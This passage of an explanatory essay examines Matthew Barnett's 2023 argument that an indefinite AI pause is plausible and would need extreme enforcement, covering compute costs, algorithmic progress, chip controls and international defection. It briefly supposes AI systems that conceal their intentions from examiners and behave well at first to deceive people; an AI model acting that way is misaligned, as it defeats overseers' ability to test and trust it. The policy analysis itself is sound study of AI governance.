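# Matthew Barnett on indefinite AI pauses and the enforcement they would need

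## Barnett's 2023 essay and how a short pause could become a long one

In an AI pause, companies or governments stop building more capable AI systems for some period, usually by halting training runs above a set size. People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have proposed pauses of a few months, of decades, and of no stated length. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, then at the AI trends research group Epoch AI, argued that a very long pause was a real possibility and probably a bad idea. He has since co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI and aims to automate the whole economy, though he has written that his doubts about pause proposals predate the company.

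The argument grew out of an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover all the key actors and be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that it was not seeking a halt to all AI research, or to the use of systems already on the market.

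Some 30,000 people had signed the letter by September, but Ben West (2023), in *Debate series*, thought it unlikely to bring about a pause. West invited eleven people to argue the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Barnett was one of them, and the forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page dates his essay to 19 September. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), who summed up the debate in *Pause For Thought*, noted that the organisers could not find a participant to defend the six-month pause itself. The participants argued over longer or more conditional versions, and quite often over what "pause" meant.

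### Basic terms

Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, pointed out under West's announcement that an undefined "pause" most likely means a government policy that stops training runs above some threshold of computing. Training an AI model means building it, which takes large amounts of computing. Researchers measure this in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing.

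Under a ceiling of that kind, people still find methods that need less computing for the same result, which the field calls algorithmic progress, and chips still get faster and cheaper. Alexander explains that a short pause might slow the search for better methods a little, since researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, but it would not slow hardware at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the accumulated capacity, called a "compute overhang," and AI ability would rise in one jump instead of in steps.

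The jump grows with the length of the pause. Barnett uses a historical rate at which the price of computation halves every two to three years. At that rate, the same budget would buy between ten and thirty-two times as much computing after ten years, before counting any gains from better methods.

### What Barnett claims

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett defines advanced AI as AI that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at an inference cost below $25 per subjective hour (roughly, an hour's worth of the system's thinking). He defines an indefinite pause as a set of legal restrictions that delays the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and has no fixed, predictable end date, though it need not last forever.

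Under these two conditions, a licensing system that slows AI by four years is not an indefinite pause, and neither is a twenty-year ban with an expiry date in the statute. Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose restrictions that meet both conditions. He does not derive this range from a model or give a deadline, so it is best read as a judgement that the outcome is too likely to ignore.

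Barnett thinks such a pause would probably do more harm than good. He grants that it would give people more time for safety research, philosophy and working out policy, but he expects those benefits to shrink with each added year while the harms grow. He says only that he is "quite uncertain" about brief pauses. He also accepts that AI carries foreseeable risks and that nobody has yet worked out how to deploy it safely. He mentions compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems as alternatives, but adds that it is hard to hold a firm opinion on either without the details.

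The demand for a very long halt predated Barnett's essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, had called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide". Two decades earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated that, on utilitarian assumptions, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss could be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

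### Three routes to a long ban

Barnett begins with past moratoriums. Some ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 halt to "gain of function" experiments, which make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Others became law, as when the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the treaty of 1963. The cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often temporary halts become permanent. The nuclear example is also less straightforward than it looks, because the moratorium collapsed after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before the treaty was signed.

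A long AI ban could come about most directly through explicit legislation, with governments outlawing advanced AI much as many have outlawed human cloning.

A long pause could also begin as a temporary measure that governments keep extending. Barnett's example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then made it part of a programme to close all its reactors. It is a good example, but Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had loosened it only in 2010. The moratorium lasted because closing the plants already nearly had a political majority behind it. A pause on AI would be most likely to follow the same course where a long pause already had similar support.

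In the remaining route, regulators ban nothing but set requirements so strict that nobody can meet them at a tolerable cost. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, yet nuclear capacity there has barely grown since 1990. Barnett argues that this is in part because regulators could keep tightening the rules without any obvious limit. A commenter objected that he had relied on one author with a stake in the nuclear industry, and that overruns from poor project management explain much of the high cost. Barnett replied that he had written "in part", that he had also linked to a critical review of that author's book, and that he did not know the subject well. The example shows that an industry can stall while remaining legal, though how much of the stall to blame on regulators is disputed.

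Alexander's clearer example is housing in California, which the state has restricted so heavily that he considers new building effectively banned. He suggests that nobody a century ago would have thought this possible without a police state. Barnett replied by email that American zoning dates from a 1926 Supreme Court decision and that people at the time did worry about where it would lead. He added that an AI ban differs because it can have no exceptions, since a ban in the United States achieves little if somebody can train the same system in Switzerland. Alexander reasoned that obstruction alone could not hold AI back for decades, but the record of other industries made him say "maybe".

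### Why a pause might not end on schedule

Barnett thinks a temporary moratorium would tend to continue by default, mainly because companies would bear the burden of proving their systems safe. Many people asking for a pause fear above all that an AI will conceal its intentions, even from careful examiners, in which case good behaviour in tests proves little. Barring a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, he does not expect any company to prove a new system safe within six months, and he doubts that it could be done even in decades. A government that had promised to lift the pause once AI was safe would therefore have no grounds for lifting it.

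Overhang also pushes toward a longer pause. Critics usually raise it against short pauses, because of the jump when the pause ends. Barnett argues that officials would see that jump coming. The longer they had waited, the larger it would be, and the more reason they would have to wait again or to loosen the rules very slowly, which he counts as having much the same effect as an indefinite ban. One possible way round this is a cap on computing that rises every year, so that less capacity piles up behind it, as Lukas Gloor described in a comment on West's announcement. But a government would have to adopt such a schedule at the outset, while it still felt able to commit to one.

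Some people may also support the ban for reasons other than safety, such as fear for their jobs or a preference for things as they are. Advocates who asked for a short pause on safety grounds would not control when it ended. One otherwise sceptical commenter found this the most persuasive part of the essay, because a movement to protect jobs could easily become far more influential than the people worried about extinction.

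### Objections from the debate

David Manheim, whose essay *What's in a Pause?* (Manheim, 2023) opened the debate, thought Barnett was attacking a proposal that serious advocates did not support. Manheim proposed a conditional moratorium under which existing systems would stay in use and safety research would continue. An international body would sort future models into those it bans, those that need approval and those that developers may release freely. Each ban would be indefinite, but experts would relax it as they came to agree that a given type of system was safe. In the comments under Barnett's essay, Manheim called this a stop button and said it was foolhardy not to build one merely because the extra time might turn out to be unnecessary.

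Barnett replied that he had no objection to rules that block dangerous systems and allow safe ones, if anyone knew how to write them. But he argued that "moratorium" ordinarily means not building the technology until the moratorium ends. Tens of thousands of people had signed a letter that used the idea in that sense, he said, and he was entitled to take them at their word. Holly Elmore, a participant who organises protests against AI companies, gave some support to his reading when she told Alexander that the people campaigning mostly want a long pause.

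Barnett and Manheim's disagreement over words matters less than their disagreement over standards of safety. Manheim wrote in the same exchange that he wanted continued restrictions, "forever", on any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". That is very nearly the test Barnett believes no developer can pass. If Barnett is right about proof, Manheim's conditional moratorium would become indefinite without anyone having chosen that. If regulators would accept good evidence instead of proof, the two men's positions are close. Manheim shifted his position somewhat during the debate. In remarks that Alexander quotes, he said he was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that governments would keep a rule after agreeing that it no longer served a purpose.

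Other critics thought a pause would end too soon. One commenter expected AI ability to spread to the countries with the laxest rules until the rest felt forced to resume. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by the EleutherAI researcher Nora Belrose, predicted similar pressure, with progress outside the pause limiting how long participants could maintain it. Barnett answered that he had called the slide from a short pause to a long one only "somewhat plausible", not very likely. He could hardly dismiss the critics' point, since his own argument about enforcement relies heavily on competitive pressure. That argument is compatible with his claim that a pause could become long only because his definition requires a delay of a little over ten years, while his warning about extreme enforcement concerns bans lasting more than a few decades.

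A harsher critic in the comments put the chance of a worldwide pause at "a flat zero". He listed ten parties able to compete in AI, including China, Russia, Israel and the United States, gave each a 20% chance of agreeing, and multiplied to get about one in ten million. Another commenter replied that these decisions are not independent, since every government can see the same evidence that AI is hard to control. If the ten decisions were perfectly correlated, the chance would be one in five. The critic countered that the reward for defecting grows as more rivals hold back, and that rulers who don't answer to voters would need their own reasons to agree. Barnett pointed instead to the breadth of potential opposition to AI, from workers and environmentalists to cultural conservatives, and said he would be surprised if that did not raise the odds of a ten-year delay above 10%. The estimate depends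 on how closely governments' choices would track one another, and neither side had data on that.

### The forecast and the record of 2026

Barnett also predicted that as AI improved, there would be more calls for regulation and "an increase in the intensity of what is being asked for". That has happened. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed giving government the power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

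No government has enacted anything that meets Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a 90-day wait has an end date. The clearest proposal for a long halt, a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes from advocates, not a legislature. Congress has three major frontier AI bills before it and has passed none of them, according to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Three years without a ban do not support the upper end of the forecast, but they do not refute it either, because it had no deadline.

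The bills do bear on which route is most open. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement resembles the deployment licence that Barnett prefers to a pause, but on his account of nuclear power, such requirements can also bring a legal industry to a standstill. Whether the MONITOR Act had that effect would depend on how much evidence of safety the regulator demanded.

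## Why cheaper training would make a ban harder to enforce

Barnett thinks a ban would get harder to enforce every year. As the cost of training a forbidden system fell, more people could afford to train one, and the authorities would have to watch all of them.

### What a human-level system might cost

Barnett starts from the human brain, which shows that human-level intelligence can run on a device that weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a 32-year-old's brain has performed about 10^24 operations. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person should therefore reach human level with about 10^24 FLOP of training. In 2023 Barnett estimated that this much computing would cost around $1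 million.

Somebody would have to pay the cost of training only once, because people could then copy the trained system cheaply. Barnett thinks the system might be small enough to run on consumer devices. He also sees no reason for the cost of training to stop falling at the brain's level, since the brain did not evolve to be cheap to produce in a modern economy.

### How fast a price rise would wear off

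Besides the halving of computing prices every two to three years, Barnett relies on an estimate of algorithmic progress by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* expresses their result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, which corresponds to halving times of about five to fifteen months.

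Barnett then imagines an international ban that raises the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, to eleven times its old level. About 3.5 halvings would cancel that increase (2^3.5 ≈ 11). Hardware progress alone, at two to three years per halving, would do so in 7 to 10 years. If methods also improved at the computer-vision rate, the cost of training a given system would halve 1.7 to 1.8 times a year, and the ban's effect on cost would be gone in about two years.

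Both results assume that the ban slows neither trend.

### From cheap training to a police state

If training cost $1 million, the authorities would need to watch companies, universities and some rich individuals. Ten more halvings would bring the cost to about $1,000, which many households could afford. Hardware progress alone would take 20 to 30 years to reduce the cost that much. This fits Barnett's claim that "plausibly the only way" to sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades is a global police state.

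Governments can find chip factories, but better training methods are ideas, which are harder to find. Barnett believes they come mostly from small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and insights that researchers share online. He argues that stopping them would require worldwide monitoring and a police force to suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech." The enforcement would also have to outweigh the wealth that a country or a person could gain by breaking the ban.

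To show what such a regime might look like, Barnett borrows a scene from Nick Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology could devastate civilisation by default. In the scene, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom was describing how a world government might control a danger that almost anyone could afford to create, so the scene suits the $1,000 stage of Barnett's argument much better than the $1 million stage, when far fewer people would need to be watched.

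Barnett also expects the damage to outlast the ban. He writes that East and West Germany had similar political cultures before the country was divided, yet people in the east are still substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians. He fears that the distrust and corruption of a pause regime could persist similarly. The German case is good evidence that decades under a regime can change how people vote after it has gone, but it is weaker evidence about trust or corruption, which voting for a socialist party does not measure.

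Barnett calls this conclusion uncertain and says it depends on "hard-to-answer questions about humanity's ability to coordinate." He does not accuse pause advocates of wanting a police state. He would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thinks the arguments that such a catastrophe is coming are too abstract to justify building a police state.

Zach Stein-Perlman objected that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that modern governments have grown greatly in size and scope. His essay had allowed for both outcomes, arguing that an indefinite pause looks worse whether enforcing it is infeasible or merely terrible. But a collapsed pause would be less bad than totalitarian rule. If Stein-Perlman is right,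 an attempted pause would probably collapse, perhaps after giving safety research many more years.

### Whether the trends would survive a ban

The assumption about hardware is the easiest to dispute. One commenter pointed out that a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would also discourage companies from developing better ones, since the industry's large profits pay for its rapid progress. Barnett noted in another exchange that video games need the same kind of chips, so some of the market would remain. A supporter of an indefinite pause answered that governments could begin by banning only huge concentrations of chips. He expected that governments would have stopped hardware development as well by the time the limits had to reach home computers.

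The commenter is probably right that progress would slow, but slower hardware progress would not keep the ban effective in Barnett's example. If hardware stopped improving and methods kept advancing at the computer-vision rate, better methods would still offset the elevenfold increase in about two years and seven months. The argument therefore depends mainly on algorithmic progress.

A commenter observed that the 10^24 FLOP estimate assumes AI training will become as efficient as human learning. Barnett replied that he had said only that this would "eventually" be possible, and he argued that it required only continued algorithmic progress during the pause. He also rejected the idea that evolution had given the brain a head start that engineers could not match, arguing that the human genome is small and the part that distinguishes people from chimpanzees is even smaller.

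This reply makes the claim more defensible, but it also changes what the $1 million means. That was the price of the computing in 2023, when nobody could have built a human-level system for that amount. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times Barnett's figure, and GPT-4 could not automate nearly all intellectual labour. If a ban stopped algorithmic progress, the cost might never fall to the brain-based level. If algorithmic progress continued, an error in the estimate would only cause a delay. Even if the true requirement were a hundred times higher, hardware progress alone would make up the difference in 13 to 20 years.

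### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers have since measured progress in language models directly, and most of their estimates are higher than the one Barnett used. Using data up to 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The median line gave a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

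In 2026 Ho reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He warned that his guess might change from one day to the next. The rate is hard to estimate because developers seldom publish how much computing they use, few tests of ability stay useful for long, and the statistical models assume that all labs' methods are equally good.

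Some of the measured progress might also disappear under a ban. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how little computing developers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computing. A ban on larger models would leave developers without more capable models to distill, although they could still use existing ones. Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the progress, because some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

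Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious difficulty for Barnett in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern components from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. At small scale, all the improvements they tested together cut the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. These included the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The researchers then compared the transformer with the older LSTM design at increasing sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

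When they extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over about a decade might be as little as 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware they assume over ten years.

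If these results hold, a limit on computing would itself slow algorithmic progress. Developers could not get the gains that appear only in large training runs, and they would struggle to identify promising methods that look ordinary in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues list regulation among the limits that might have this effect. A government could then slow the spread of better methods without censoring research papers, which would remove part of Barnett's reason for thinking that enforcement would require a police state.

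It is hard to say how large that part is. A run of 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than Barnett's 10^24, so the slowest rate does not apply to the systems he has in mind. The experiments were also small, and Epoch AI criticises the attempt to extrapolate from them across about five orders of magnitude. Ho adds that AI ability improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

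Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author compared the models and open data collections of 2019 with later ones in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). On what they call a naive reading, better data engineering accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. This could make a ban harder to enforce, because governments would have to restrict the collection and filtering of text as well as research on model design, and much of that work has harmless uses. But it could also make enforcement easier, because AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and an industry of that size is easier to watch than scattered researchers with good ideas.

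The table applies each rate to Barnett's elevenfold price rise, with hardware prices halving every two and a half years. It also uses his assumption that the ban slows neither trend.

| Yearly fall in the computing required | Basis | Time to cancel the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware alone | 8.6 years |
| 1.35-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, very small runs | 4.2 years |
| 2.5-fold | Computer vision, the rate Barnett used | 2 years |
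| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 21 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 11 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest estimate | 7 months |

Even the slowest rate of algorithmic progress roughly halves the time that hardware progress alone would take. A ban that only made chips more expensive would not last long, and some pause advocates agree. Peter Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI, yet he accepts much of Matthew Barnett's reasoning. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he writes that controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. If AI systems could do the research, restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective.

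He also agrees about copying. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments may have no way to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. He concludes that governments should stop anyone from training such models, because that is far easier than controlling their use.

### Leaks in existing chip controls

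Existing US restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China give some idea of how controls fail. Chinese laboratories found that they could use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. On 19 November 2026 a new US rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

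This leak differed from the one Matthew Barnett predicts because the chips were in commercial data centres, which regulators can find and license, rather than in small computers scattered around the world. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely. Such a serious delay suggests that large amounts of computing are still hard to replace with better methods. But Moonshot would still be releasing models, which an indefinite pause would have to prevent.

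Smuggling is closer to what Matthew Barnett fears, because smuggled chips may leave no records for investigators to follow. Peter Barnett treats smuggling as a particular concern, but he notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips. For now, governments could monitor most of the supply without entering anyone's home. They would still have to worry about the rest, because even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a large secret training run.

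### Whether a pause would drive research out of sight

AI development might become less concentrated after a pause. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued this in *Press Play To Continue* in 2026, after two members of Congress proposed a moratorium on building data centres. He considers it lucky that AI currently depends on enormous facilities and a complex supply chain, because governments can see who is building what. He fears that if a pause broke up the present industry, its successor might not need such facilities or such a supply chain.

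The AI researcher David Krueger replied that Leicht was treating a pause as a fresh draw from a set of possible futures, when its purpose is to buy time to improve this one. Leicht accepted that he had not developed the idea well and explained it further. The chips might survive a pause, he wrote, but the companies and investors behind them probably would not. People would still know that advanced AI was feasible and would still want the money or power it could bring. Some would look for other ways to build it, perhaps deliberately choosing methods a pause movement would not notice. Krueger's answer addressed the politics of a pause and how likely Leicht thought a catastrophe was, but not this point.

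Matthew Barnett expects known methods to get cheaper, while Leicht expects the ban itself to change which methods people look for. Leicht offers no evidence that a powerful method with modest computing needs exists, and the results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that researchers without large computers would have trouble recognising one. But those results cover only methods developed up to 2023, and a pause of several decades would leave a long time to search. Peter Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient approach speculative but considers its discovery almost impossible to reverse.

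## Whether countries would keep a ban without being forced

Even if governments could detect every forbidden training run, they would still need a reason not to start their own. Barnett's second argument is that breaking a ban would be so profitable that no voluntary agreement could last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he writes that a country that developed advanced AI on its own might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

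He bases this on models of economic growth in which AI takes over people's work, so the number of workers no longer limits output. The growth required depends on which country breaks the ban. If the rest of the world's economy didn't grow, a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the share of the United States, could overtake all other countries combined by growing about 12% a year for ten years. A country with 1% of world output would need about 58% a year, a rate no country has ever kept up for a decade. But a much smaller gain could still tempt a country to break the ban.

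Barnett compares a country that develops AI while others ban it to a tax haven. Governments would collect more revenue if every country taxed capital at a fairly high rate, but any country that sets a low rate attracts capital from the others. Tax havens have therefore survived several international attempts to eliminate them. Barnett argues that AI offers a country far more than low taxes do, so he expects an agreement to ban it to be even harder to keep.

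The comparison with tax havens has two weaknesses. A tax haven only has to pass a law, whereas a country that wanted to build advanced AI would, for now, need chips that very few factories make. Governments also don't regard low taxes abroad as a threat to their citizens' lives. The survival of tax havens shows that mild pressure fails against a strong incentive, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do to a country they thought might get everyone killed.

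### World government and war

Barnett thinks a sufficiently long pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join. One commenter pointed out that the most obvious holdouts, China and Russia, have nuclear weapons, and that nobody could destroy their chip factories without invading. Another agreed that a complete halt would probably require some kind of war, though not necessarily a world war, and thought even a world war would be worth it. MIRI's draft agreement also has to deal with countries that don't join.

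Barnett cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism in the First World War, as a warning. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell argued for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government, because he thought nuclear annihilation was otherwise inevitable. Barnett writes that events proved Russell wrong. One commenter replied that it was too early to tell, since nuclear weapons still exist.

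Barnett says little about arrangements between a voluntary agreement and a world government, such as a treaty that a few powerful states enforce with inspections and sanctions. These might be enough while chips remain scarce. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power, especially if they allow safety research and approved systems to continue, because somebody has to decide which systems to approve.

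Barnett thinks this counts against campaigning for a long pause, whether a world government would be impossible to build or would do too much harm. But he cannot make both objections at once, because a pause that nobody can enforce cannot also produce a lasting tyranny, although a failed attempt to enforce it could still start a war.

Stein-Perlman objected that states would abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule, but his argument was mainly about campaigning. He argued that even if an indefinite pause required totalitarianism, asking for a pause would barely make totalitarianism more likely, and most of the benefit would come from shorter or looser restrictions. He thought that even campaigning for an indefinite pause would do more good than harm. Barnett answered that people should not campaign for something bad in the expectation that they will fail and get something good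 instead. Stein-Perlman replied that he had never called an indefinite pause bad.

Barnett's rule is sensible for campaigners, who have to defend what they ask for, but it does not show that Stein-Perlman underestimated the risk. Barnett's evidence for that was the large share of people who already live under autocracies and Bostrom's observation that human societies have kept getting larger, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions. This evidence makes a world government easier to imagine, but it does not show that a campaign for a pause would make one more likely.

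### If AI endangers whoever builds it

One commenter thought the tax-haven comparison would fail if countries broadly agreed that advanced AI was dangerous. The commenter argued that dictators would not want to lose power to a superintelligence, and that AI is more like a biological weapon, which threatens the country that makes it as well as its enemies.

Barnett doubted that countries would agree on the danger. Governments already burn fossil fuels despite acknowledging the risks, he said, and Vladimir Putin has tried to expand Russia's power at considerable personal risk. AI could also bring prosperity, unlike biological weapons. Above all, he argued, "all it takes is one successful defector nation". His example was Sweden, which declined to impose lockdowns during the Covid pandemic when other Western countries did.

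Sweden broke with a consensus, but its choice put mainly its own residents at risk, so other governments had little reason to stop it. They would have a much stronger reason to stop a country from building dangerous AI, because that would endanger everyone. Biological weapons are better evidence for Barnett's view, because the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing them and developed them anyway, even though they offered no economic gain.

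Another commenter argued that a country could not profit from breaking a pause while the pause was still needed. If it could get rich from advanced AI without destroying the world, it would have more or less solved the safety problem, and the pause would no longer be necessary. If it had not solved the problem, its people would die before they could enjoy the wealth. Barnett asked whether the commenter would change his mind if AI raised American growth to 5%, 8% or 10% a year without killing everyone. The commenter did not think growth could stay above 10% for more than a year before AI began improving itself rapidly and caused a catastrophe.

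This argument works only if governments recognize the danger before they see the profits. Barnett and many of his critics agree that a dangerous system might behave well at first to deceive people. A government could then enjoy several years of growth, conclude that the warnings were mistaken and carry on. Whether countries defect depends on their beliefs about the risk, even if those are wrong.

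### A taboo like the one on human cloning

The same commenter thought that people who accepted the danger would develop a taboo strong enough to make a world government unnecessary. He compared this to human cloning, asking how many human clones had been born in a world without a police state.

Barnett agreed that a taboo might halt AI for many decades, but he thought it improbable and gave six reasons. Several well-funded companies are already trying to build advanced AI, which he believed had never been true of human cloning. Cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while advanced AI might eventually cost about $1 million to train, and only one rich person would have to do it. The reward would be larger and come sooner than with cloning. Video games need the same chips, so a taboo would have to extend to products that nobody minds. AI is just software, and few people feel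 disgust at GPT-4. Finally, he doubted the whole world would ever agree that AI threatens human survival, because the arguments are speculative and a dangerous system might seem safe.

The commenter replied that attitudes can change completely, as they did toward eugenics, which was popular in polite society until the Nazis. He also thought people might feel disgust once robots could do their jobs. But he called the lack of agreement about the danger a "massive problem" and hoped it would not take a disaster to create that agreement.

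Barnett's first reason seems the hardest to answer. Human cloning never had a large industry with investors, employees and customers who would lose from a ban. The point about price matters less while training remains expensive.

### Technologies that people have held back

A month after Barnett's essay, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) argued in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that history gives little support to the idea that stopping a technology takes a police state. Heninger was a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies. He expected that a ban on AI would stifle one field while the rest of society carried on much as before.

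He asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant begun after that year would be finished in the United States until 2023. The listener might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state was coming. In fact, tighter regulation kept nuclear power at about 20% of the country's electricity, instead of the 55.8% by 2000 that the US Atomic Energy Commission had forecast in 1973, and other industries kept growing.

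Heninger lists many other cases. The table gives the ones that bear most closely on a ban.

| Technology | What held it back | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Costly safety rules | Some countries kept building, using designs from before 1970 |
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Opposition from scientists and activists | No country has deployed it on a large scale |
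| Nuclear weapons | Treaties against their spread and testing | About ten countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Treaties and a strong taboo | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
| Genetic modification of humans | Bans and moratoriums | A researcher in China did it and was arrested |

The last column supports Barnett's view more than Heninger's. If one successful defector is enough to defeat a ban, then nuclear weapons, biological weapons and human gene editing are all partial failures. Heninger answers that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing others from copying it. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, where skilled people, capital and customers come together, and that if regulation breaks up such a cluster, the work does not usually move abroad. Countries that ignore international rules also tend to be poor places for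 new research. He notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear arsenals similar to those of the superpowers in the 1940s and 1950s.

Countries can also enforce some laws beyond their borders. Barnett had worried that somebody could train a banned system in Switzerland. Heninger points out that American prosecutors had officials of FIFA, football's governing body, arrested in Switzerland for corruption, partly because the officials had used American banks. But those arrests needed Swiss cooperation, and American prosecutors could not expect the same from China or Russia.

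Heninger's distinction is important, but it also means that his argument weakens as AI advances. A ban in 2023 would have had to prevent several inventions that have since been made. As developers complete more of the work before a ban, the ban would increasingly have to stop copying, which he considers harder than preventing invention.

#### How closely the cases resemble AI

Rick Korzekwa reviewed his colleague Heninger's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, he estimates the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. Geoengineering, for example, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion.

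He mainly doubts whether anybody could have captured that value. Much of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power would be better public health, which does not add to a power company's profits. A country that used geoengineering to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. So no single company or country may have been very tempted to pursue these technologies, even though the world gave up a great deal by not doing so. Korzekwa expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering.

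Barnett sees two further differences between nuclear power and AI. An unauthorised nuclear plant is easy to recognise while it is being built, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one updating a search engine. And two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. AI rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power might therefore still not be good enough.

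In the comments, another reader added examples of failed bans, including those on alcohol, drugs and online piracy. All three are much easier to hide than a nuclear plant. He also mentioned China's failure to keep silk production to itself, though that secret lasted for centuries. Whether AI training would be as hard to hide as a nuclear plant depends largely on how much computing it takes.

Heninger thinks policymakers are less tempted by AI than Barnett assumes. They hear extravagant promises about many technologies and cannot easily tell which ones are true. In 2023 he guessed that few of them expected AI to raise annual growth above 20% within ten years, and that many might expect it to add about one percentage point. Countries have turned down other technologies with rewards of about that size.

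Pause advocates have to convince governments that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. A government that believes this may also believe that AI could make it extremely rich or win it a war. Campaigning for a ban could therefore make governments more tempted to break it, unless they also come to believe that nobody can control the technology.

#### Fifty years or a thousand

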